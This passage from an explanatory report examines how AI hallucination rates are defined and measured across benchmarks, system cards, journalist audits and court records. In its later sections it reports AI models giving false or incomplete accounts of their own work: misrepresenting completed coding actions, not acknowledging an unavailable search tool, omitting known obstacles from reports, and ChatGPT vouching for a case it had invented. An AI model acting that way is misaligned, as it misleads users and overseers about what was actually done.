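Any of the three middle figures could reasonably be reported as a benchmark's hallucination rate. The error rate is the chance that someone who asks such a question gets a false answer. The wrong share of attempts is the chance that an answer is false once the model has given one. The wrong share of non-correct responses is how often the model, when it doesn't give the right answer, gives a false one instead of, for example, declining to answer.

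The net scores are equal only because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. With an error penalty of 3, Model A would score −30 and Model B 10. With no penalty, Model A would lead by 20 points.

The share of non-correct responses that are wrong can also rise when a model improves. If Model B learned the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it would have 70 right, 10 wrong and 20 abstentions. Its error rate would still be 10%, but this share would double from 17% to 33%. This share therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

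### SimpleQA and the choice of questions

SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), is a set of questions meant to be easy to grade but hard to answer. Each question is meant to have a single, indisputable answer, and the researchers looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Older question sets such as TriviaQA had become too easy by then. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 40% accuracy on SimpleQA. In the open-rubric experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reached 71%.

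Choosing questions that an early model failed keeps a test useful for longer but biases the sample. For example, suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. If the test keeps only the 200 that the first model missed, the first model scores zero. The second will probably answer some of those 200 correctly, so it will look much better, although both did equally well on the full set. Neither score measures how often the models are wrong on the original 1,000 questions, let alone on the questions people usually ask.

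The filter also raises the share of questions whose reference answers are wrong. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and the first model never matches one of them. It is marked wrong on all 20, and if it knows 80% of the 980 sound questions, it also fails 196 of those. The test keeps these 216 questions, so the share with a wrong reference answer rises from 2% to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but any filter that keeps apparent failures will have this effect unless someone checks the answers afterwards.

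SimpleQA contained wrong reference answers and covered topics unevenly. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) addresses both problems by filtering and editing the original questions down to 1,000, and improves the grader's instructions. Scores on the smaller set are less precise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.8 with the original 4,326. It is worth losing some precision if the questions removed were faulty, since a larger sample doesn't correct a wrong answer key.

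The corrected set still comes from questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a newer test, FACTS Parametric, that spreads this bias over several models. Its 2,104 questions reflect what users want to know and were hard for a group of open models, and people then verified them. The researchers also confirmed that each answer appears in Wikipedia, which developers can use for pretraining. This makes a wrong answer less likely to mean that the fact was unavailable, but the test is still harder than an ordinary sample of questions.

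### AA-Omniscience

A model with a search engine still needs some knowledge of its own. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives an example in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement for one of its tests. When asked about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software), a model that doesn't know the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

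The test covers more than 40 topics in six areas: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The first version had 6,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, a language model wrote them from academic and industry sources.

The main result is a net score from −100 to 100, which was called the Omniscience Index in the first version. The test also reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines as

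incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This is the wrong share of non-correct responses, the measure that gave 75% for Model A.

A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a net score of 0 and a hallucination rate of 0%. When the test appeared in November 2025, most models had a net score below 0. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above 0, led by Gemini 3 Pro with 13 points, followed by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8.

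In version 1.1, released on 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. The new version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, without tools. Net scores fell by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6. Removing easy questions lowers scores by itself, so the fall does not mean that the models got worse.

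The company also combines the test with eight others in an overall ranking, its Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy has a weight of 10% in the index, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model can answer more questions correctly, make no new errors and still get a lower overall score. For example, a model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong and 10 abstentions per 100 questions gets 8.4 points toward its overall score. If it correctly answered five of the questions it had declined, its net score would rise from 46 to 51, but its points toward the overall score would fall to 8.2. Its hallucination rate would rise because the same 22 errors would be a larger share of its non-correct responses.

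### How GPT-5.5 could lead on accuracy with a rate of 86%

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions on the first version correctly, the highest accuracy of any model at the time. Its hallucination rate was 86%. The two figures fit together because the second leaves out every correct answer:

error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy) = 0.86 × 0.43 ≈ 0.37

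Of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got about 57 right and 37 wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 6. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives a net score of about 20. The model rarely abstained when it lacked the right answer.

The same article gives hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude must have answered at most 36% of all questions wrongly, so it made fewer errors than GPT-5.5 whatever its accuracy. At an accuracy of 45%, for example, it would have been wrong on about 20% of the questions.

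GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher on the test than GPT-5.4, mostly because it recalled more facts. In a set of 100 questions, correcting one wrong answer raises the net score by two points, because it removes an error and adds a correct answer. If GPT-5.4 had got 50 right and 44 wrong, correcting seven of those errors would account for the whole gain, while the hallucination rate would fall only from 88% to 86%.

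When xAI's Grok 4.20 didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one in roughly 22% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. Its share of wrong answers among all questions must have been lower. Readers often mistake such a figure for a share of all questions, as Voss (2026) does in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, which says that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions put to it.

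### Scores in November 2026

Artificial Analysis listed these leaders for version 1.1 at the start of November 2026. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Place | Net score | Accuracy | Wrong share of non-correct responses (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% |
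| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% | Command A+, 14% |

OpenAI released two more models that month, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. At maximum effort, Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 55% for Sol. If the accuracy ranking includes Fable 5.1, Astra got at least 68% of all questions right and at most 19% wrong.

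The two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on the net score is too small to mean much. If the 3,000 questions are a random sample of possible questions, Fable's score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is large enough to take seriously.

Raising a model's effort setting near the top of its range seems to add little recall. Fable 5.1's accuracy differs by one point between its two highest settings, and an earlier Artificial Analysis page shows the same difference for GPT-5.5. Results on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult exam questions, also suggest that recall is a weakness. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 got 78% of the reasoning questions right but only 58% of the knowledge questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%.

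### Does a model that knows more guess less?

Any two of the three published measures are enough to calculate the rest. For Gemini 4 Carbon, whose net score is 54 and whose hallucination rate is 11%,

accuracy = (0.54 + 0.11) ÷ 1.11 ≈ 0.59

The table covers six models. The launch figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test. Figures are rounded, and the last column shows the hallucination rate as the test defines it.

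| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Wrong share of non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 53% | 40% | 7% | 13 | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

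From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 18 points and the error rate fell by 12. GPT-5.5 gave a partial answer or none on only 6% of questions, half as often as GPT-5. It made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly, not because it more often declined to answer.

Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is close to that of GPT-5.5, but it was wrong on about 5% of the questions instead of 37%. The two models took different versions of the test, but scores differ too little between versions, on average, to explain a gap of that size. Most of the gap comes from the questions that Carbon declined to answer. Of the answers it attempted, about 7% were wrong, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5.

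Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good; otherwise, Fable 5.1 is.

Models that recall few facts can also decline to answer rather than guess. Jackson and colleagues put Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B in a group with lower accuracy and low hallucination rates, and suggest that such models suit systems that can pass a question on to a search tool. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, is an extreme case and once had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if that is most of them.

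The newer results show that a model can know a lot and still abstain, but that more knowledge alone doesn't make it abstain. They don't show what does, because the models come from different companies and differ in much more than their willingness to guess. The hallucination rate is also an imperfect measure of that willingness, because it counts confident misconceptions the same way as guesses.

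### Grader error, leaked questions and prompts

The fewer errors a model makes, the more the test's own mistakes affect its score. If the grader wrongly marked 2% of correct answers as incorrect, those mistakes would account for about a quarter of the errors counted against Gemini 4 Carbon, but only about 6% of those counted against Fable 5.1. A wrong reference answer can also cause a correct response to be counted as an error. Short answers are easier to grade than long responses are to check for abstention, but graders still make mistakes on them.

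Partial answers can also distort a comparison. Suppose Model A, from the example with 100 questions, replaced ten of its wrong years with the correct decade, and the grader marked these as partial. Its hallucination rate under AA-Omniscience's definition would fall from 75% to 50%. A correct decade is better than a false year, but someone who needed the year would still not have it.

Another problem is contamination, which occurs when test questions and their answers end up in a model's training text. A model that has memorised the answer to a SimpleQA question does know that fact, in a sense, but its score overstates how much it knows about similar facts outside the test. SimpleQA is exposed to this because it has been public since 2024. Half of the questions in FACTS Parametric (1,052) are private, and Artificial Analysis tests models on private questions and publishes a separate set.

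Comparing scores on the public and private questions can reveal contamination, because a model that has trained on the public ones should do better on them. Across 86 models in October 2026, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between the two net scores, with an average difference of 0.2 points. The company had adjusted the new public set to give results consistent with the private one, so this agreement is weaker evidence against contamination than it would otherwise be. The comparison will be more useful for later models, which will have had time to train on the published questions.

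The prompt can matter more than any of these problems. In Kalai and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions by default but almost none when told to guess. Under the AA-Omniscience definition, that instruction would raise its hallucination rate from 25% to 98%. Because o4-mini guessed either way, its rate would rise only from 97% to more than 99%. The two models therefore differ clearly only when the prompt permits abstention.

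## How are long answers and source-based answers checked?

A grader can mark a closed-book answer by comparing one fact with one reference answer. A biography or a piece of legal advice may contain dozens of facts, some true and some false, and no reference answer lists them all. Researchers therefore check each claim in these answers separately.

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry and taught at Oxford." A second model splits the text into atomic claims, each of which states one fact and makes sense by itself, so "she" becomes "Marie Curie". This text has five: the place of birth, the year, the two prizes and the job at Oxford. The checker then searches for evidence on each claim and labels it supported or unsupported. The first four are supported, but the fifth is not, because Curie taught in Paris. The score, which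 researchers call precision, is the share of claims that are supported, here 4/5 or 80%.

The method goes back to FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which checks biographies against Wikipedia. LongFact (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of prompts that call for long answers about concepts and objects. Its checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses Google. According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a search query for each claim, receives short extracts from the pages Google finds, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

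SAFE uses only extracts from pages, so it may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false one if an extract is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues consider the method good enough for facts an encyclopedia would contain, but weak for obscure or technical ones.

### Why precision is not enough

A model can raise its precision by saying less. The table compares two answers to a request for a detailed biography, on the assumption that the reader wants 40 supported facts.

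| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 40 | 2 |
| Unsupported claims | 10 | 0 |
| Precision | 80% | 100% |
| Recall (supported claims ÷ 40, at most 100%) | 100% | 5% |
| F1 | 89% | 10% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The combined score is high only if precision and recall are both high, so the two-fact answer no longer scores higher. But the result depends on the target number of facts. If the reader wanted only two, both answers would have full recall and the short one would score higher. This recall measure also counts every supported claim equally, so a model could reach the target with trivia.

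Precision on the older tests is now very high. OpenAI ran five reasoning models, including GPT-5 and o3, on FActScore and the two parts of LongFact with web browsing. The average hallucination rate, the share of claims that failed the check, was between 0.6% and 5.7%. Fan and colleagues point out that the rate on LongFact can be as low as about 1% for the GPT-5 family even without browsing. They attribute such results partly to the choice of topics, which the web usually covers extensively.

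### Summaries and supplied documents

A faithfulness test checks a model's answer only against the document the model was given. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a well-known leaderboard for summaries. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, scores each summary for consistency with the original article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

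As models improved, they clustered at the top of Vectara's original leaderboard, which no longer separated them well. In response, Vectara introduced a richer set of articles and updated its method. It keeps the articles private, which limits contamination but prevents outsiders from inspecting disputed cases. Each summary gets a single verdict, however many errors it contains.

A summary that only copied the article's first sentence would be faithful, so this kind of test also needs a rule against evasive answers. In FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, judges first disqualify any response that does not adequately address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses.

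The documents in the first version were up to 32,000 tokens long, or about 20,000 words, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*. They came from fields such as finance, medicine and law, and the tasks included summarising, answering questions and rephrasing. Several models judge each answer, and the final score averages their verdicts. This limits the influence of any one judge, which matters when the company that runs the test also makes some of the models being tested.

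In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) combined this test with three others in the FACTS Benchmark Suite. FACTS Parametric is the closed-book test described in section 6, FACTS Search tests whether a model can find and combine information with a search tool, and FACTS Multimodal uses questions about images. The overall FACTS score is the average of the four accuracies. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with 68.8%. It scored 69.0% on Grounding, with a margin of error of 2.1 points, and 46.1% on Multimodal, so its other two scores must average about 80%. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how the model will do on any one kind of task. About three in ten of its Grounding responses failed even with the document in the prompt, though some may have been inadequate rather than unfaithful.

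### HalluHard's questions and citations

Tests with short answers have also become easy for models that can search. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search on SimpleQA, a test in which about 3% of the items are faulty. In February 2026 they released HalluHard, which they designed to remain difficult for models with reasoning and web search. It has 950 opening questions in four domains.

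| Domain | Questions | Where they come from | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 250 | Existing legal test questions, plus 50 modelled on California bar exams | Is testimony about the defendant's travel plans admissible? |
| Research | 250 | Abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half rarely cited and half famous | How do survival analysis methods handle censored observations? |
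| Medical guidelines | 250 | Guidelines that were public before 2023 | What is the role of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment? |
| Coding | 200 | Requests about Python, R, Scala and Elixir | Which five Scala libraries implement a gossip protocol? |

After the model answers, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation. It does this twice, so each conversation contains three answers. Outside the coding domain, every question comes with an instruction to cite a source inline for each factual claim.

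A judge built around GPT-5-mini extracts the claims and their citations, then searches for the sources. Unlike SAFE, it can download whole web pages and PDFs, and it searches until it has enough evidence, for at most five rounds. It then picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and checks whether the cited source exists and matches the citation (reference grounding) and whether the source supports the claim (content grounding). A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

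One example cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA to support the claim that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation details are correct, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper was real would miss the error.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three domains with citations and sampled five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per model and domain. They argue that a fixed sample reduces the advantage of making few claims. It stops long answers from counting more than short ones, but a model that makes five safe claims will still score higher than one that makes thirty useful claims and gets some wrong.

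The judge reads each coding answer as a whole, because code rarely comes with citations and a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same answer. It looks for packages that do not exist, faulty imports, and uses of functions or options that a package lacks, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`. If it finds any of these errors, the whole answer counts as a hallucination.

### Results with and without web search

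The table gives HalluHard's hallucination rates for some of the models. In the first three domains, the rate is the share of sampled claims that failed, and in coding it is the share of answers with at least one error.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
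| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

HalluHard's own *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* gives about 30% for both configurations with web search, but that is accurate only for Claude. All of these models came out between August and December 2025, so the figures are better evidence of which kinds of error persist than of how often the newest models make them.

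The averages mix two different measures. When coding is excluded, the rates with search are 30.6% for Claude and 45.7% for GPT-5.2, and the gap between them nearly doubles.

Search fixed most of the citation errors. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Content grounding failures were much more common and fell less evenly, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. Claude may therefore have done better partly because it chose sources that are easier to read, which are not always the sources a researcher would want.

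The rate was slightly higher with search in two cases, Claude's on coding and GPT-5.2's on legal questions, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Later turns, reasoning and obscure facts

In the three domains with citations, models hallucinated more in later turns. The researchers suggest that a model builds on its earlier mistakes, much as in the snowballing errors described in section 5. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later in the conversation, depending on the model.

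This is probably only part of the explanation, since most of the incorrect references did not reappear. The questions also changed. In the legal domain, the simulated user was instructed to ask specific follow-ups focused on precedents or principles, and specific questions are often harder to answer from memory. Coding conversations also narrowed, but there the rate fell, because fixing one function gives a model fewer chances to invent something than building a whole program does. An experiment that put the same question first in one conversation and third in another would separate the two effects.

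Reasoning helped OpenAI's models, lowering GPT-5's average rate from 71.8% to 64.8%. But DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one (76.8% and 75.8%, respectively), and GPT-5's Python answers got worse with reasoning.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce errors either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. At higher effort, both models made more claims and cited more references, which Fan and colleagues say creates more opportunities for error. Making more claims would by itself raise the number of errors, but the share of claims that are wrong rises only if the extra claims are less reliable than the others.

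A separate experiment used 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. Some questions were about obscure but real things, such as a painting shown in a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations, and others were about invented things, such as the elevation of "Mount Everbriar". Models tended to abstain on the invented things and give false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers attribute this to the traces that real but obscure things leave in the training text, which give the model a chance of guessing right. This fits the finding that a familiar name can switch off Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal even when the model lacks the fact. A test made up only of invented names will therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

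### How reliable are the automatic checkers?

Two postgraduate students took around 10 hours to check just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. At that speed, checking 1,500 claims for one model in one domain would take about 125 hours, so the researchers needed an automatic judge. The table shows how often different checkers agreed with the labels the students settled on together.

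| Comparison | Does the reference exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge was the best of the three at checking content, and it cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. But it beat SAFE by only about seven claims, all from one domain.

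Percentage agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. Without web search, every model in the main experiment failed on at least three-quarters of its research claims. If the ten answers were similar, a judge that rejected every claim would agree with the students at least three-quarters of the time. It would be more useful to know how often the judge rejects claims that people accept and accepts claims that they reject.

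Some disagreements come from the claims rather than the checker. No search can settle whether a scientist was "highly influential", so a vague answer is harder to fault than a precise one. Partly supported claims are more common, and their effect on the score depends on how the text is split into claims. If only the dose is wrong in the sentence "The 2016 guideline recommends the drug for adults over 65 at 10 mg a day", a checker that treats the sentence as one claim counts 100% of the claims as unsupported, while one that checks the year, the age group and the dose separately counts 33%.

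HalluHard fails a claim that has only partial support. It also fails a legal citation with a wrong year or page number, even if the judge can tell which case the model meant. A correct statement of the law with a wrong page number therefore counts the same as an invented case.

Other rules are lenient. The judge extracts only claims with a citation, so a model that leaves out the citation for a doubtful statement avoids the check. If a website blocks the judge, the judge records a technical problem rather than a hallucination.

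The reference can be wrong too. Like a faithfulness test, HalluHard passes a model that repeats a mistake in its source. A checker that relies on Wikipedia has the same weakness, and may also reject a true claim that Wikipedia omits. Fan and colleagues add that when a claim contradicts Wikipedia, the model may have learned it from another source rather than invented it.

### Why the rates are not comparable

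The GPT-5 family can get about 1% of its claims wrong on LongFact, while GPT-5 without reasoning has an average hallucination rate of 71.8% on HalluHard. The rates differ because HalluHard has harder questions, requires exact citations and applies a stricter rule for partial support, and because the two benchmarks use different units, as shown in the table below.

| Test | What gets a verdict | What the checker compares it with |
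|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Each claim | Wikipedia |
| LongFact with SAFE | Each claim | Extracts from Google results |
| Vectara | The whole summary | The supplied article |
| FACTS Grounding | The whole response | The supplied document and the request |
| HalluHard, except coding | Each sampled claim with a citation | The cited source |
| HalluHard, coding | The whole response | What the judge finds on the web |

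The unit alone can change a rate many times over. Suppose every answer contains 20 claims, and each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The hallucination rate is 2% if the test counts claims. If it counts answers with at least one unsupported claim, the rate is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Closed-book tests include declined questions in the total, but long-answer tests check only the claims a model makes. Unless a long-answer test also measures recall, a model can improve its score without penalty by leaving out facts it is unsure of.

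## How often do false statements appear in real use, and do people notice?

Benchmark writers choose hard questions, so benchmark scores don't measure the error rate in ordinary conversations. Only the companies that run the assistants can sample those conversations at scale.

One OpenAI test comes fairly close to everyday use. It uses thousands of prompts meant to mirror real ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access checks the answers. The table gives the results from the GPT-5.2 system card as the website Aigazine reports them.

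| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If 5.8% of responses (about one in 17) contain a major error and errors are independent, someone who reads 20 responses has a 70% chance (1 − 0.942²⁰) of seeing at least one with a major error.

The size of the improvement depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Aigazine describes it as a drop of roughly 30 to 40%, but GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. Compared with GPT-5, incorrect claims fell by 27% and responses with a major error fell by 21%.

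### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's later cards use harder prompts. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for two updated ChatGPT models, describes three sets of them. One represents real conversations that depend heavily on facts, and another consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The third contains conversations, stripped of identifying details, that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. A grading model with web access looked for errors, and OpenAI measured the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim.

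GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were about 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the others. These are relative reductions, so the remaining error rate depends on the starting rate. A 60% cut would take a rate of 30% down to 12%, or a rate of 3% down to 1.2%.

For the flagged conversations, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the specific error that the user flagged. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least. An improvement there would reach the most people, because the August card associates the lowest reasoning settings with the vast majority of use. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later in September,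 also made substantially fewer errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations contain an error and users flag 50 of those 500. If the same model answered the 50 flagged prompts again, it might avoid some errors by chance and still be wrong on 35. Its error rate would be 70% on the flagged set, compared with 5% across all conversations.

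Choosing prompts this way can also make a new model look better than it is, much as SimpleQA's filter lowered the score of the model used to select its questions. Every flagged conversation is in the set because an earlier model got something wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those earlier models, part of Astra's advantage comes from the selection. The second measure is especially prone to this bias because it is based on errors that the earlier models had already made.

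The set of flagged conversations also excludes every error that users missed or didn't bother to report. A patient may have no reason to doubt an invented dose, even if they would flag a wrong date in a biography they know well. A model could therefore improve on flagged conversations and still make as many of the errors that people don't notice.

### The figure that changed on launch day

OpenAI also published a much lower figure for Astra. The Filipino version of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

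Astra's figure changed on the day of release, 3 September. It was 4.2% in early archived copies of the announcement and 2% in one saved at 5:20 pm Eastern time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Fortune's reporting. OpenAI replied that most results vary by a few percentage points with the model version, test software and run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of the performance users would get.

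The benchmark probably measures false claims about what the model can do, such as which tools it has, rather than the share of ordinary answers that contain a falsehood. The announcement says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is close to the 2.9-fold difference between 12.2 and 4.2. A model could do well on this benchmark and still invent a court case. The system card's change log records a correction to the health scores on 22 September but, through 29 September, none to the results on flagged conversations.

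### False reports about the model's own work

Assistants that carry out tasks can also make false statements about what they have done. In one test from the Astra card, a model does coding work and writes a final report, and OpenAI counts misleading statements about completed actions, checks, access to tools or work supposedly still running in the background. In another test, the task normally calls for a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this.

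At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed the search test ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports, and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such reports. The ratios are more informative than the absolute rates would be, though they too might differ in normal use.

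OpenAI also simulated more ordinary work by running GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 tasks drawn from its employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and labelling the results for misbehaviour. Lower-severity flags appeared on 14.80% of tasks, compared with 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Concealed uncertainty and deception were among the categories that fell most. But the flags also cover problems such as ignoring instructions, so most of that 14.80% may be unrelated to false statements.

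The two models in OpenAI's next release performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's November card. A user could wrongly conclude from such a report that the job was finished, even if every sentence in it were true. Reiter, who judges a text by what its readers end up believing, would presumably count that as a hallucination.

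### Journalists check answers about the news

People outside these companies can ask an assistant ordinary questions and have experts read the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC did this for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public-service media organisations in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

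The journalists assessed whether each answer was accurate, was properly sourced, separated fact from opinion, and gave enough context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%.

The 45% figure includes answers that are true but badly sourced or lacking context, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The 20% figure is closer to one, though it includes outdated information as well as invented claims. For example, some assistants still named Francis as the pope after his death. That answer had been true, and a model that relies on old training text will repeat it unless it searches for newer information.

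Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any other assistant, largely because of its sourcing. All of these answers date from the first half of 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the products people use now. The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of answers to its own questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in this one.

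The raters were well qualified to spot errors in coverage of their own countries. They also worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants use and which may lose readers to the assistants, and this could have made them stricter, particularly about attribution. Ordinary readers would probably have caught fewer problems, since few open the cited article to check whether it supports the answer.

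### What court cases can count

Courts are one of the few places where somebody has a strong reason to look up every reference. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury, and his lawyers filed a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge ordered copies. The passenger's lawyers then submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. One of these lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

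Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of cases from around the world in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material an AI system had hallucinated. Most entries involve invented citations, but false quotations and other made-up material also count. The database had about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 by early November that year.

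That is rapid growth, but the number of cases depends on several things besides how often models invent material:

cases found = filings × share written with AI × share of those with invented material left in × share that a court identifies

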